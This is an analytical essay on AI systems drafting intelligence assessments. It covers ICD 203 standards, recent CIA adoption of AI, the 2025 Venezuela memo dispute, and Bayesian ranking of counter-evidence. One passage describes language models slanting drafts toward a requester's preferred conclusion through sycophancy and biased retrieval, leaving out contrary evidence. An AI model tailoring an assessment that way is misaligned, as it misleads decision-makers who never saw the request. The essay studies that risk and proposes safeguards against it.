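# Attaching the strongest counter-evidence by default to machine-written intelligence assessments

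## Machine-written assessments and the request for a particular conclusion

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement about something a government cannot easily see, such as another state's plans or who is behind a series of attacks, together with the supporting information and reasoning. Analysts at intelligence agencies write assessments from intercepted communications, satellite pictures, reports by human sources and public material, and officials use them to make decisions. Agencies have begun to give some of the drafting to AI systems, which brings back an old problem. The official who orders an assessment may already want a certain answer, and a system designed to follow instructions may supply it. One possible remedy is that when someone asks for a particular conclusion, the system writes the draft and, by default, attaches the strongest evidence against that conclusion, unless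 someone with authority switches this off.

Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation in *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal. Decision-makers delegate observation and interpretation to a service that can go where they cannot, but they keep the decision. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former executive reviewer of the President's Daily Brief, the main daily intelligence document for the US president, similarly writes that an assessment tells decision-makers what the evidence suggests and what risks may follow, and that they are free to dismiss it.

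The person who orders an assessment (the requester) is often not the person who uses it (the reader). Congress, for example, requires by statute an annual survey of threats from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The latest is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), and its intended readers include policymakers, the armed forces and domestic police. The statute sets the subject and leaves the conclusions to the analysts. But an official may ask for "an assessment that" something is so, or ask how a foreign government is doing something when nobody has yet established that it is doing it. The requested conclusion is the judgement that a request names or plainly favours. A reader who never saw the request cannot allow for any influence it had on the assessment.

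### How far machines write assessments now

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech in Washington that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and would put AI "coworkers" into the platforms its analysts use, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The coworkers would help draft key judgements (the short conclusions at the head of an assessment), edit for clarity, and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, the profession's rules for sound analysis. They would also help sort incoming material and flag trends for people to investigate. Ellis said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them, but he expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and the agency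 will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that Ellis said coworkers would be on all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

Accounts disagree on how much of that first report people wrote. Semafor describes it as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* repeats Politico's phrase "fully autonomous". The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the Washington policy organisation that hosted the event, called it "AI-assisted" in its summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. SCSP's wording is probably the safer reading, because it fits better with the rest of what Ellis said about keeping people involved. But SCSP, Government Executive and Semafor do not give the report's subject, its readers or the checks the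 agency ran on it, so the question stays open. The answer matters less for a rule about counter-evidence, because a judgement drafted by an AI system is a machine-written assessment whether or not a person signed it off, since a signature does not show that anyone looked for what the draft left out.

The push has continued since April. In June the White House told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*. The same article describes two systems already in use. Osiris, a CIA-made tool used by all 18 US intelligence agencies, summarises public material, and ChatDIA is a language model that the Defense Intelligence Agency runs on a top-secret network. On 30 June the CIA's director, Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, told a government and industry audience that the agency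 would take "smart risks" and could not wait for a risk-free approach, but insisted that only people can decide which path to follow. By 8 September, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*, Ellis was saying that the CIA was already giving officers advanced models. A week later Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reported that the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency were all changing to support rapid adoption.

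None of the announced plans sends a machine's draft straight to a minister or president. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, told the SCSP summit that analysts should be free to experiment widely so long as unrefined outputs do not reach policymakers. That leaves analysts to filter the drafts, and another panel at the summit raised automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a confident machine output even when it is wrong. An analyst who receives a fluent, well-sourced draft may correct its sentences without asking what it leaves out. The planned coworkers would be an obvious place to apply a counter-evidence rule, since they are meant to check drafts as well as write them, but the agency would then rely on the same kind of system for both tasks.

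### The standards in ICD 203

US agencies already have rules on contrary evidence. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets five standards that bind every US intelligence agency. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine "tradecraft" standards on matters such as sourcing, uncertainty and argument. Agencies must apply the standards in a way that suits each product's purpose, sources, deadline and customers, so a one-paragraph item for a morning briefing need not look like a forty-page study.

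The directive addresses contrary information twice. Under objectivity, analysts "must consider" alternative perspectives and contrary information. Under clear argumentation, products "should" acknowledge significant supporting and contrary information that affects their judgements. So analysts are required to consider contrary information and strongly expected to show it to the reader. An analyst could satisfy both provisions without naming the item that most weakens the conclusion, because the directive doesn't specify which contrary item to show, how much room to give it or where to put it. A default that always requires the strongest counter-evidence is stricter than the directive on this point.

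The directive goes further than a default of attaching the strongest evidence against one conclusion. Under the directive, analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially where a judgement faces serious uncertainty or complexity, or where an unlikely event would have grave consequences. They should discuss the assumptions behind each alternative, how likely it is or what it would mean for US interests, and name indicators, which are future observations that would make it more or less likely.

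Two other provisions limit the form of a counter-case, the passage that sets out the counter-evidence and what it implies. The first is that analytic products should present a clear main message up front, which makes it hard to open with the case against. The second is that they should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. A drafting system that hedged its conclusions until none made a definite claim would break the second provision, however many contrary reports it listed.

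The directive's independence provision bears most directly on a request for a particular conclusion. It bars analysts from distorting or tailoring an assessment to serve an audience, an agenda or a policy view. Read strictly, this forbids writing an assessment to order. An official may ask analysts to test whether a government is behind an attack, but if the official asks for an assessment that says it is, the directive does not allow analysts to provide one unless the evidence supports that conclusion. Attaching counter-evidence does not solve this problem, since the headline judgement may still follow the request rather than the evidence, but it gives the reader a way to notice when that has happened.

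Agencies have trouble enforcing independence even among human analysts. In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 CIA products for failing standards of tradecraft and political independence, as Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*. An outside advisory board had picked them from hundreds of products over a decade, and an internal review under Ellis agreed. The former reviewer writing in The Contrarian read the three reports that the agency released and found clear judgements, cited reporting and no advice on policy. With only three of the 19 public, outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Pressure may also affect what analysts write in the first place. Two former officials and one serving official told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with White House views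 for fear of retaliation, according to NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*. The officials did not name the topics. Reviewers can seldom tell from the text alone whether a preference influenced an assessment's judgement. They can more easily check whether it contains the strongest contrary evidence, at least if they can see the same files.

The directive also fixes the vocabulary of probability. An assessment that states how likely something is must use one of two sets of terms, which cover the same seven bands:

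| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to keep to one set of likelihood terms, and a product that mixes sets must carry a disclaimer. No likelihood is given as 0% or 100%. Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

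The bands are uneven, and "likely" covers 25 percentage points. If a contrary report lowers a judgement from 78% to 57%, the odds that the judgement is right fall from about 3.5 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1, but the term is still "likely". A much weaker report that lowers a judgement from 82% to 78% changes the term from "very likely" to "likely". A reader who sees only the terms will therefore learn little about how much the contrary evidence weighed, and may wrongly conclude that the weaker report was the stronger one.

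The 2015 text of ICD 203 still stands, with small changes. ODNI has since amended it to require yearly training in the standards and to put an independent official, the Analytic Ombuds, at the head of a network of people across the agencies who hear complaints about bias and politicisation. The director approved the standards again in June 2023. A July 2026 copy of the Federation of American Scientists' list of directives gives ICD 203 its original date, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits these amendments. A 2026 opinion piece calling for reform is better evidence. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, published in The Cipher Brief, complains that the directive puts relevance to the decision-maker only fifth among nine standards, on the sixth page of eight, and that tradecraft risks becoming a bureaucratic performance. The nine standards and eight pages match the 2015 text.

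ICD 203 does not mention AI. Its standards apply to all analytic products, so they cover an assessment that a machine drafts and an agency issues. Many of the duties, however, belong to "analysts", who must be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, and it is not obvious who has that duty when a model writes the first draft. A report from the Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, examined whether AI can meet the standards. It discussed two at length, the separation of information from judgement and the analysis of alternatives, and called for an update to ICD 203 to make clear who is responsible for the analysis.

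### Why a language model may lean towards the request

A language model has no career to protect, as a human analyst usually does, but it can still slant an assessment towards the requested conclusion in at least three ways. First, it produces text by continuing from what it is given, including the request. Most documents that open by announcing that a government directs an armed group go on to argue it, so a model that has learned from such documents will tend to do the same. Second, developers then train the model towards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate an answer higher when it does what they asked and agrees with what they already think. Researchers call the resulting habit sycophancy. Third, a drafting system often searches an archive before it writes. If it searches with the words of the request, it will mostly find reports that mention the requested conclusion,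 and evidence for a rival explanation may never reach the model. In that case even an even-handed model would write a one-sided draft. How strong each effect is, and how much instructions can reduce it, need to be measured.

### Country A and the armed group

Suppose an armed group based in Country A has been raiding villages in a neighbouring state. An official in the neighbour's defence ministry asks an AI drafting system for an assessment concluding that Country A's government directs the raids. The assessment will go to the defence minister, who has to decide whether to threaten Country A with retaliation and has not seen the request.

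Two rival explanations are that Country A's government tolerates the raids without ordering them, or that it cannot control the group. The difference matters a good deal to the minister. If the government directs the group, threats might persuade it to order an end to the raids. If it only tolerates the raids, pressure might still persuade it to start policing its border. If it has lost control of the group, it could not stop the raids even if threatened, and retaliation would weaken the only force that might restrain the raiders.

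The files hold four relevant reports. Captured raiders carried rifles from Country A's army stocks. Its border guards have let raiding parties return unhindered. A human source says, second-hand, that an official in Country A's interior ministry picks the targets. On 4 May the neighbour's listening service recorded an army officer of Country A ordering the group's commander to call off a raid, but the raid went ahead two days later.

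A drafting system could write the requester a fluent page from the rifles, the border guards and the human source, and every sentence would be accurate. Its only fault would be that it left out the recorded call. Checking the page for false statements would not reveal that omission, so fact-checking cannot replace a rule about what a draft must include.

### A counter-case and its near relations

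The counter-case in this assessment might read: *On 4 May an army officer ordered the commander to call off a raid, and it went ahead on 6 May; this is hard to explain if the government directs the group.* It names a specific piece of evidence and states which way that evidence points. Assessments contain several other passages that look similar but serve a different purpose.

A caveat marks a limit on what the analysts know, such as *We have had no reporting from inside the group's leadership since March.* The minister learns that there is a gap, but gets no reason to think the government is less likely to be directing the group than tolerating it. A reader who already believes the government is directing the group can accept the caveat without changing their mind. A system can also attach a caveat to any judgement without opening the files.

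A confidence level rates the basis for the judgement: *We have low confidence in this judgement, because it depends heavily on one source with second-hand access.* This is more useful to the minister than a bare caveat, and might well lead to an order for more collection. But it still leaves out the recorded call, and a reader cannot tell from the rating whether there is contrary evidence or only thin evidence in favour.

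A recorded dissent is a statement that someone disagrees, such as *The foreign ministry's analysts judge that Country A tolerates the raids but does not direct them.* Under ICD 203, significant differences between agencies should be brought to the customer's attention. A dissent carries weight because an institution backs it, and it often comes with reasons, which may include a counter-case. But it exists only if another body has looked at the question and reached a different view. If a single system drafts the only assessment, there is no dissent to record, however strong the contrary evidence. There can also be a dissent without strong contrary evidence, when two agencies read the same reports and weigh them differently.

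A full analysis of alternatives compares every plausible explanation: *Direction best explains the human source's account, toleration best explains the border guards' conduct, and loss of control best explains the raid of 6 May. Payments from the interior ministry to the commander would point to direction.* The directive's standard on alternatives describes something like this, and Richards Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which scores each item of evidence against every explanation, is a well-known way of doing it. The full analysis favours no explanation at the start, whereas a counter-case starts from the requested conclusion and looks for evidence against it. The full analysis is better when there is time for it and the minister will read it. But it is longer, and a hurried reader may miss the recorded call among the other evidence. A counter-case can fit in two sentences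 on the same page as the main judgement.

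## What the default should require, and when it applies

Adding two sentences about the recorded call takes almost no effort, but a rule must specify which assessments need such a passage. The rule could plausibly take four forms. A drafting system could attach a counter-case every time, only when the request named or favoured a conclusion, or only when the counter-evidence would materially change the estimate. Or it could attach nothing and include all the evidence for and against in the main estimate.

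Suppose the rifles, the border guards and the human source together make it 60% probable that Country A's government directs the raids, and the recorded call lowers that to 30%. The defence minister would then read a quite different page under each of the four versions.

| Version | What the system must judge first | What the minister receives |
|---|---|---|
| Always attach | Which contrary item is strongest | The requested conclusion, with the recorded call beside it |
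| Attach on request | Whether the request favours a conclusion | The same page, but only if the system recognises the request as loaded |
| Attach if material | How far the call moves the estimate | The same page, but only if the system sees that the call matters |
| Estimate only | The probability, given everything in the files | "Unlikely" (30%), with no separate passage on the call |

Probability theory favours the estimate-only version. If 30% is the right figure, it already accounts for the call, and a minister who then reads about the call may count it twice. This version also fits ICD 203's ban on tailored assessments best, because the headline follows the evidence rather than the conclusion the official requested. But the minister has to take the number on trust. A system that never found the call would report 60%, and nothing on the page would show that the figure was wrong. The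 minister may also know something the system does not, for instance that the officer on the recording had already lost his command. That would change what the call implies, and only a reader who knows about the call can make the correction.

The default should probably require both an honest estimate and an attached counter-case. If the system attaches the call but keeps the headline the official ordered, the minister gets a page whose headline conflicts with the attached evidence. If the headline moves to 30%, the call becomes a main reason for the estimate, so the page should also give the best evidence that the government does direct the raids.

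If the system attached a counter-case only when it was material, a reader could infer from its absence that nothing serious stands against the judgement. But the system would have to weigh the counter-case before deciding whether to show it. A model that leans towards the request will tend to underrate the counter-case and leave it out, and the reader will never see the mistake. Any threshold also needs a defensible test of what counts as material.

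If counter-evidence is attached only to loaded requests, the system has to recognise them. That is easy in the Country A case, where the official asked outright for a conclusion. It is harder if the official asks how Country A directs the raids, which assumes that it does. It is harder still if the official has learned that loaded requests bring a counter-case, and so asks a neutral question but supplies selected files.

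### The Tren de Aragua memo

In early 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of all the US intelligence agencies, about the ties between Venezuela's government and Tren de Aragua, a gang that formed in a Venezuelan prison. This is nearly the question in Country A. The administration's plan to deport alleged members under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 depended on the answer, because the Act applies to citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. On 26 February the council concluded that the government did not control the gang. On 15 March President Trump invoked the Act anyway, proclaiming that the gang acted at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government.

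The New York Times revealed the contradiction on 20 March. Four days later Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, to "rethink" the assessment. Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported the exchange in the same newspaper that May. Kent wanted a new version by the end of the week, one that reflected "basic common sense". He argued that sending violent gang members to the United States was the act of a hostile nation, even if Venezuela's government "isn't specifically tasking or enabling" the gang. On 3 April he wrote that the council needed to do some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. He asked for a plain statement that Venezuela gave the gang's leaders sanctuary, and for more about the Biden administration's border policy. Collins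 accepted some of the edits.

The final version, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), is dated 7 April and keeps the main judgement that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FactCheck.org's *Intelligence Memo Undercuts Trump’s Immigration Argument* quotes the council's reasons. Venezuelan security forces saw the gang as a threat and had clashed with it from time to time since at least 2016. The agencies had not observed the government directing the gang, and they would expect to detect the coordination and funding that this would probably require. The gang's loose structure would also make it hard to direct.

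FBI analysts accepted the main judgement but added that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate to the United States and used them as proxies there and in four South American countries. They based this on what migrants in US custody had told investigators, and most of the agencies did not find it credible. The council pointed out that detainees might accuse Venezuela's government in the hope of a lighter punishment. Some law enforcement reports contained claims that officials had given the gang money or material support, but the council could not verify that the sources had access to such information, and even these reports contained no claim that the officials directed the gang.

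Kent's motives are harder to establish. Emily Harding's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggests two explanations. Kent and Gabbard may have pressed the council to support the president, or Kent may have wanted a refresh because more than a month had passed and interviews with detained migrants had produced new information. Kent's defenders similarly told the Times that he was trying to show more of what the agencies knew. This second explanation is weaker because the FBI had already dissented in part from the February memo, based on information the other agencies had rejected. Kent's remark about the document being used against the president also suggests a political motive. Yet, according to Savage and colleagues, he was happy with the final memo and ordered its declassification,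 although it still contradicted Trump. Perhaps he wanted a change of emphasis more than a reversal.

The government released the memo on 5 May, after a freedom of information request, and on 13 May Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office accused them of politicising intelligence. Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025) reports that its officials cited whistleblower complaints that Collins was "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda. The office told AP that she had fired the two because they opposed Trump, but gave no examples. The Week's *Gabbard fires intelligence chiefs after Venezuela report* reports that Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Gabbard was purging officials over a report the administration found inconvenient. Harding finds the allegations against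 the two officials "extremely difficult to believe". The timing supports the critics' account but doesn't prove it.

If an official had asked a drafting system for an assessment concluding that Maduro's government directs the gang, the system could have filled a page with accurate statements. It could have cited the reports of money and material support, the officials who probably profited from migration, and the gang leaders' escape, possibly with help from low-level military and political figures, when the government cleared their prison in 2023. The default would have required it to include either the armed clashes or the lack of evidence of orders and payments as well.

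How much the missing evidence counts depends on how likely the agencies were to pick up signs of direction if it existed. Suppose the other evidence made direction 60% probable. If the agencies would have caught signs of it four times in five, finding none cuts the odds to a fifth of what they were and the probability to about 23%. If they would have caught signs only one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 57%. An official in Gabbard's office argued to FactCheck.org that the FBI's information deserved more trust, partly because the other agencies had put "very limited resources" into the gang before Trump took office. That is an argument for the lower detection rate, and a good counter-case would have shown the reader that the dispute was about this rate. A drafting system could easily overlook the missing evidence, because no report in an archive records messages that nobody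 intercepted. The clashes are easier to find and depend less on how hard the agencies were looking, but they don't rule out direction, because a divided government might fight a gang that some of its officials use.

The human analysts did this without a machine default. Their memo set out the FBI's view, spent half a page on how they had judged the law enforcement sources, and named developments that might change their minds, such as weapons transfers. Its later use shows the limits of putting contrary views on the page. The Daily Signal's *Media Spins Report on How Venezuela Facilitated Violent Gang’s Invasion of US* (2025) credited the FBI's minority view to "intelligence officials" in general. Then, in a federal appeal over the deportations, the government relied on an FBI assessment without submitting the council's, according to the ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants’ Opposed Motion for Leave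 to Supplement the Record* (2025). That is the account of the migrants' lawyers, who were asking to add the memo, and the government opposed their motion. Still, contrary evidence in one document cannot help a reader who receives only another. If the FBI's own assessment had included the strongest evidence against it, the judges would have had both sides from the start.

### The argument for attaching it every time

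Kent's emails bear directly on the choice between attaching a counter-case always and attaching it on request. They did not ask in so many words for the conclusion that Venezuela directed the gang, and one of them half conceded that it might not. People who have read long extracts still disagree about whether he was asking for an update or an outcome. The argument for "always" starts from cases like this:

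1. A drafting system cannot reliably read the motives behind a request.
2. Nobody can take a rule that applies to every request as an accusation.
3. A reader who has the counter-case is harder to mislead.
4. The cost is small.

Researchers could measure whether a system can read motives by giving models requests whose background is known. The best objection is that the system doesn't need to read motives, only to spot wording that favours a conclusion, which language models do well. This is true of blatant requests, but an official can also convey a preference through the choice of files, or in a phone call that the system never hears. Requests made in good faith also produce slanted drafts, since the slant can come from the search terms. So the argument holds even if models become much better at reading people, as long as slant has sources other than intent.

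If the rule applies only to suspicious requests, anyone it is applied to can infer that the system found their request suspicious. A universal rule avoids that accusation. Officials would probably resent it less, though that is an empirical question. After the Venezuela dispute, Axios' *Scoop* described mutual distrust, with analysts fearing that Gabbard's team would shape intelligence to its politics and the team claiming that "deep state" analysts already did so. Both sides could accept a rule that treated their drafts alike. But if every assessment carries a counter-case, the minister cannot tell a draft written to order from one that began with an open question. Printing the request word for word at the top of the assessment would fix this, and would probably do more to expose a loaded request than any classifier.

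The case for the default depends mostly on the claim that a reader who sees the counter-case is harder to mislead. Whether that is true is a wholly empirical question about how readers react, and a feeble counter-case might even leave them more confident in a bad judgement than none would. The Daily Signal's reading of the Venezuela memo is a small example of a contrary view misleading people because the memo included it.

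A two-sentence counter-case takes a few seconds to read, though a longer one may take more attention than it is worth. If a person must approve each counter-case, the default also adds a step to every assessment. Such steps add up, and an official told Axios that new layers of approval had reduced the council's reports to "a trickle". Kent worried that opponents would use a document against the president, and a counter-case would give them its most useful paragraph. Officials who share that worry may order fewer written assessments and ask for more spoken briefings, which no drafting rule would cover. Nobody seems to have measured either problem.

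If all four premises hold, they support always attaching a counter-case rather than attaching it on request, but they don't show that every counter-case should be the same length. Sometimes the files contain almost nothing against the conclusion. A system that must fill the space anyway will pad it with weak points, and readers will learn to skip the counter-case. A better default would require the system to search every time and report the result, even if the result is one line: *The search found no report that makes direction less likely.* The length can then vary with the weight of the evidence, and readers can be sure that the system looked, although a report of finding nothing is only as reliable as the search.

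### Who may switch it off

There are honest reasons to leave out a counter-case. A one-line warning of an imminent attack has no room for it. Some texts are not assessments, such as an argument analysts deliberately write for one side of an exercise. The contrary evidence may also come from a source the reader is not cleared to know about. In Country A, printing the recorded call would reveal that the neighbour can listen to army officers' conversations.

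The requester should not be able to switch off the default, because it exists partly to guard against what the requester wants. The system should not decide either, since the same lean towards the request would affect its decision. That leaves the person responsible for the finished assessment, such as the head of the analytic office. But the Venezuela dispute suggests that this protection is weaker than it looks. Kent, who asked for the rewriting, worked in the office of the director to whom the council reported. If authority to switch off the default rises with rank, a senior requester can often obtain it. If career officials hold that authority, their superiors can replace them.

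Gabbard's office later required that she or her deputy for mission integration, William Ruger, approve every council report. An official there told Axios that such review was normal and would keep the council's work apolitical, while a former council member said he had never heard of intervention at that level. By June 2026 Ruger was on administrative leave and about 20 of the council's staff had left or lost their posts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Gabbard resigned that month, and Jay Clayton took over as director in August. If a rule lets the holder of a particular post turn the default off, it should therefore say what happens when that post is empty, and the safe choice is to keep the default on.

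Telling the reader that the counter-case was removed matters more than deciding who may remove it. One line is enough: *The head of the Country A desk removed the counter-case from this assessment.* The minister can then ask why. Some will object that the line hints at intelligence the reader should not know exists, but neutral wording that gives no reason mostly avoids this. They may also object that it casts doubt on a sound assessment. That objection has some force if removals are common, because a notice on every page soon becomes meaningless, which is a good reason to keep legitimate exceptions few.

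A record of each removal of the counter-case would help people who check the assessment later. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, a critical account of changes under Gabbard and Ratcliffe, proposes that Congress require agencies to disclose significant late changes to major assessments and to keep the wording from before political staff edited it. This would add work for human drafts, but a drafting system can store every version automatically, along with who removed the counter-case and when. The Analytic Ombuds, who already hears complaints of politicisation, would be a natural choice to read that log. Congress has not adopted the proposal, and *Just Security* doubts that it soon will.

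### What AI developers publish

An agency that builds a drafting tool on a commercial model also takes on the developer's defaults. OpenAI sets out its defaults in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for how models should behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" as user-level rules in the February 2025 version, which means that the person typing the request can override them. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the same version forbids the model to steer users by stressing some perspectives and omitting others, and forbids companies that build on the model to present it as neutral while it quietly pushes an agenda.

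If the official in Country A had asked who was behind the raids, these rules would have counted against leaving out the recorded call. The official asked for a conclusion instead, and in that case the rules conflict. In a study comparing people's rankings of answers with the Spec's principles, OpenAI quotes the Spec's line that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". A model could follow that rule by writing the one-sided page for the official, while the rule on omission would seem to require the other side as well. OpenAI also acknowledges there that the Spec is inherently underspecified, so that the verdict depends partly on which model interprets it.

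Both rules protect the person in the conversation, which makes them a poor fit for intelligence work. The official who asked for a one-sided page knows that it is one-sided, but the minister who reads it doesn't, and had no chance to waive either rule or insist on it.

Anthropic's approach leaves the minister in a similar position. The company's post introducing its constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, names Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users as the three parties whose instructions the model weighs. Someone who is later passed the model's output is none of these. The constitution may not govern the tool in question, since *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to general-access models and says some specialised ones do not fully fit it. A spokesperson told Perrigo, a TIME reporter, that the company did not then offer specialised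 customers a different constitution, and that government users must still follow its usage policy.

An agency that wants the default will therefore have to write it into the system itself. Both companies rank the organisation that deploys the model above the person using it, so an agency can place the rule where the requester cannot cancel it by typing an instruction. The model may still not comply. When OpenAI published the February 2025 Spec, it reported that its models followed the document significantly better than they had the previous May but still had significant room to improve. Before relying on the default, an agency would need to test it by repeatedly asking the system, in the tone of an impatient superior, to leave out the counter-case, and counting how often it does.

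## Finding the strongest counter-evidence with competing hypotheses

To attach the strongest counter-evidence, a drafting system first needs a way to compare contrary items. In the Country A file, the recorded call stood out, but many files will hold several items that each count only somewhat against the requested conclusion. One procedure for sorting them is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, set out in a 1999 book. The US government's tradecraft primer and a UK Ministry of Defence handbook both recommend it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call it perhaps the best known of the structured techniques that analysts learn.

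### The eight steps

In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and divides it into eight steps. The analyst:

1. lists the possible hypotheses;
2. lists the significant evidence for and against each, including evidence that ought to exist but does not;
3. draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and works along each row judging how consistent the item is with each hypothesis;
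4. rewords the hypotheses if necessary and removes evidence that fits all of them equally well;
5. draws tentative conclusions by trying to disprove each hypothesis, and favours the one with the least evidence against it;
6. checks how far the result depends on a few items that might be wrong or deceptive;
7. reports how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the leading one;
8. names future observations that would change the conclusion.

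Working along a row makes the analyst judge an item's diagnosticity, which is how well it separates one hypothesis from another. If the group would probably have army rifles whether Country A's government directed it or merely tolerated it, finding such rifles on captured raiders does nothing to separate those two explanations, however damning the rifles look on their own. An analyst who starts from the requested conclusion and collects whatever fits it may never notice that the rifles fit both explanations.

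The check in step 6 covers assumptions as well as evidence. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of the same book, Heuer warns that assumptions about what is in another country's national interest can influence a conclusion more than the evidence does. For Country A, one such assumption might be that no government would let army rifles reach a group it did not control.

In step 5, analysts rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent), but add up only the negative ratings. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, give an example in which hypothesis A has four ratings of 2 and one of −2, while hypothesis B has three zeros, a 1 and a −1. ACH ranks B as more likely, although A has far more evidence in its favour. They suspect that Heuer misapplied the philosopher Karl Popper's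 argument that scientists can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but few intelligence claims are universal, and a single contrary report seldom refutes them outright.

### Country A with a larger file

Suppose the listening service never recorded the call of 4 May, and the neighbour's files hold a different set of five items. The official still wants an assessment concluding that Country A's government directs the raids. The table gives the probability of each explanation before anyone looks at the five items (the prior) and the probability that each item would turn up if that explanation were true (the likelihood).

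| | Government directs the raids | Government tolerates them | Government cannot control the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | .30 | .50 | .20 |
| E1: an intercepted message in which an official congratulates the group on a raid | .60 | .40 | .10 |
| E2: captured raiders carry army-issue rifles | .70 | .70 | .50 |
| E3: an informant reports a government order | .50 | .20 | .20 |
| E4: border police arrest some of the group's fighters | .10 | .20 | .50 |
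| E5: analysts find no order in 18 months of intercepts | .20 | .60 | .70 |

All these figures are invented, but an analyst would have to make similar judgements. As with the missing evidence in the Venezuela memo, the strength of E5 as evidence depends on how likely the agencies were to catch an order. The .20 is based on the assumption that they would have caught one four times in five. If the government only tolerates the group, there is no order to catch, but the likelihood of E5 is still well below 1, because in a year and a half analysts might hear something ambiguous and take it for an order.

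Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, combines the figures. For each explanation, multiply the prior by the likelihood of every item, then divide the result by the total for all three. The official would naturally choose E1, E2 and E3. On those three items direction scores .30 × .60 × .70 × .50 = .063, toleration scores .50 × .40 × .70 × .20 = .028, and loss of control scores .20 × .10 × .50 × .20 = .002. The total is .093, so the probability that the government directs the raids is .063 ÷ .093, or 68%. Adding the contrary items gives quite different answers:

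| Evidence used | Directs | Tolerates | Cannot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| E1 to E3 | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| E1 to E3, and the arrests (E4) | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| E1 to E3, and the missing order (E5) | 41% | 55% | 5% |
| All five | 24% | 63% | 13% |

The missing order is the strongest counter-evidence because it lowers the probability of the requested conclusion from 68% to 41%, while the arrests lower it only to 49%. Someone who chose the item with the lowest likelihood in the "directs" column would have picked the arrests, which have a .10 chance under direction, against .20 for the missing order. But the arrests are also fairly improbable if the government tolerates the group, which makes them much weaker evidence against direction.

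The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. For direction against toleration, the missing order has a ratio of .20 to .60, or one-third, and the arrests have a ratio of .10 to .20, or one-half. A ratio of 1, as with the rifles, means that the item does not separate the two explanations. An analyst revises the odds between two explanations by multiplying them by the ratio, so the lower the ratio, the more the item counts against direction.

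When direction is compared with loss of control, the arrests are stronger counter-evidence than the missing order, with a ratio of one-fifth against two-sevenths. The missing order is still the strongest counter-evidence overall because E1 to E3 leave toleration as the only serious rival. If loss of control had more than 40% of the two rivals' combined probability, the arrests would be the strongest. To rank the evidence against the requested conclusion, a system therefore has to compare that conclusion with all its rivals and estimate how likely each rival is.

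The priors affect the ranking less in this case. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the probability of direction is 76% given E1 to E3, 51% with the missing order added, 56% with the arrests added instead, and 29% given all the evidence. The missing order is still the strongest counter-evidence.

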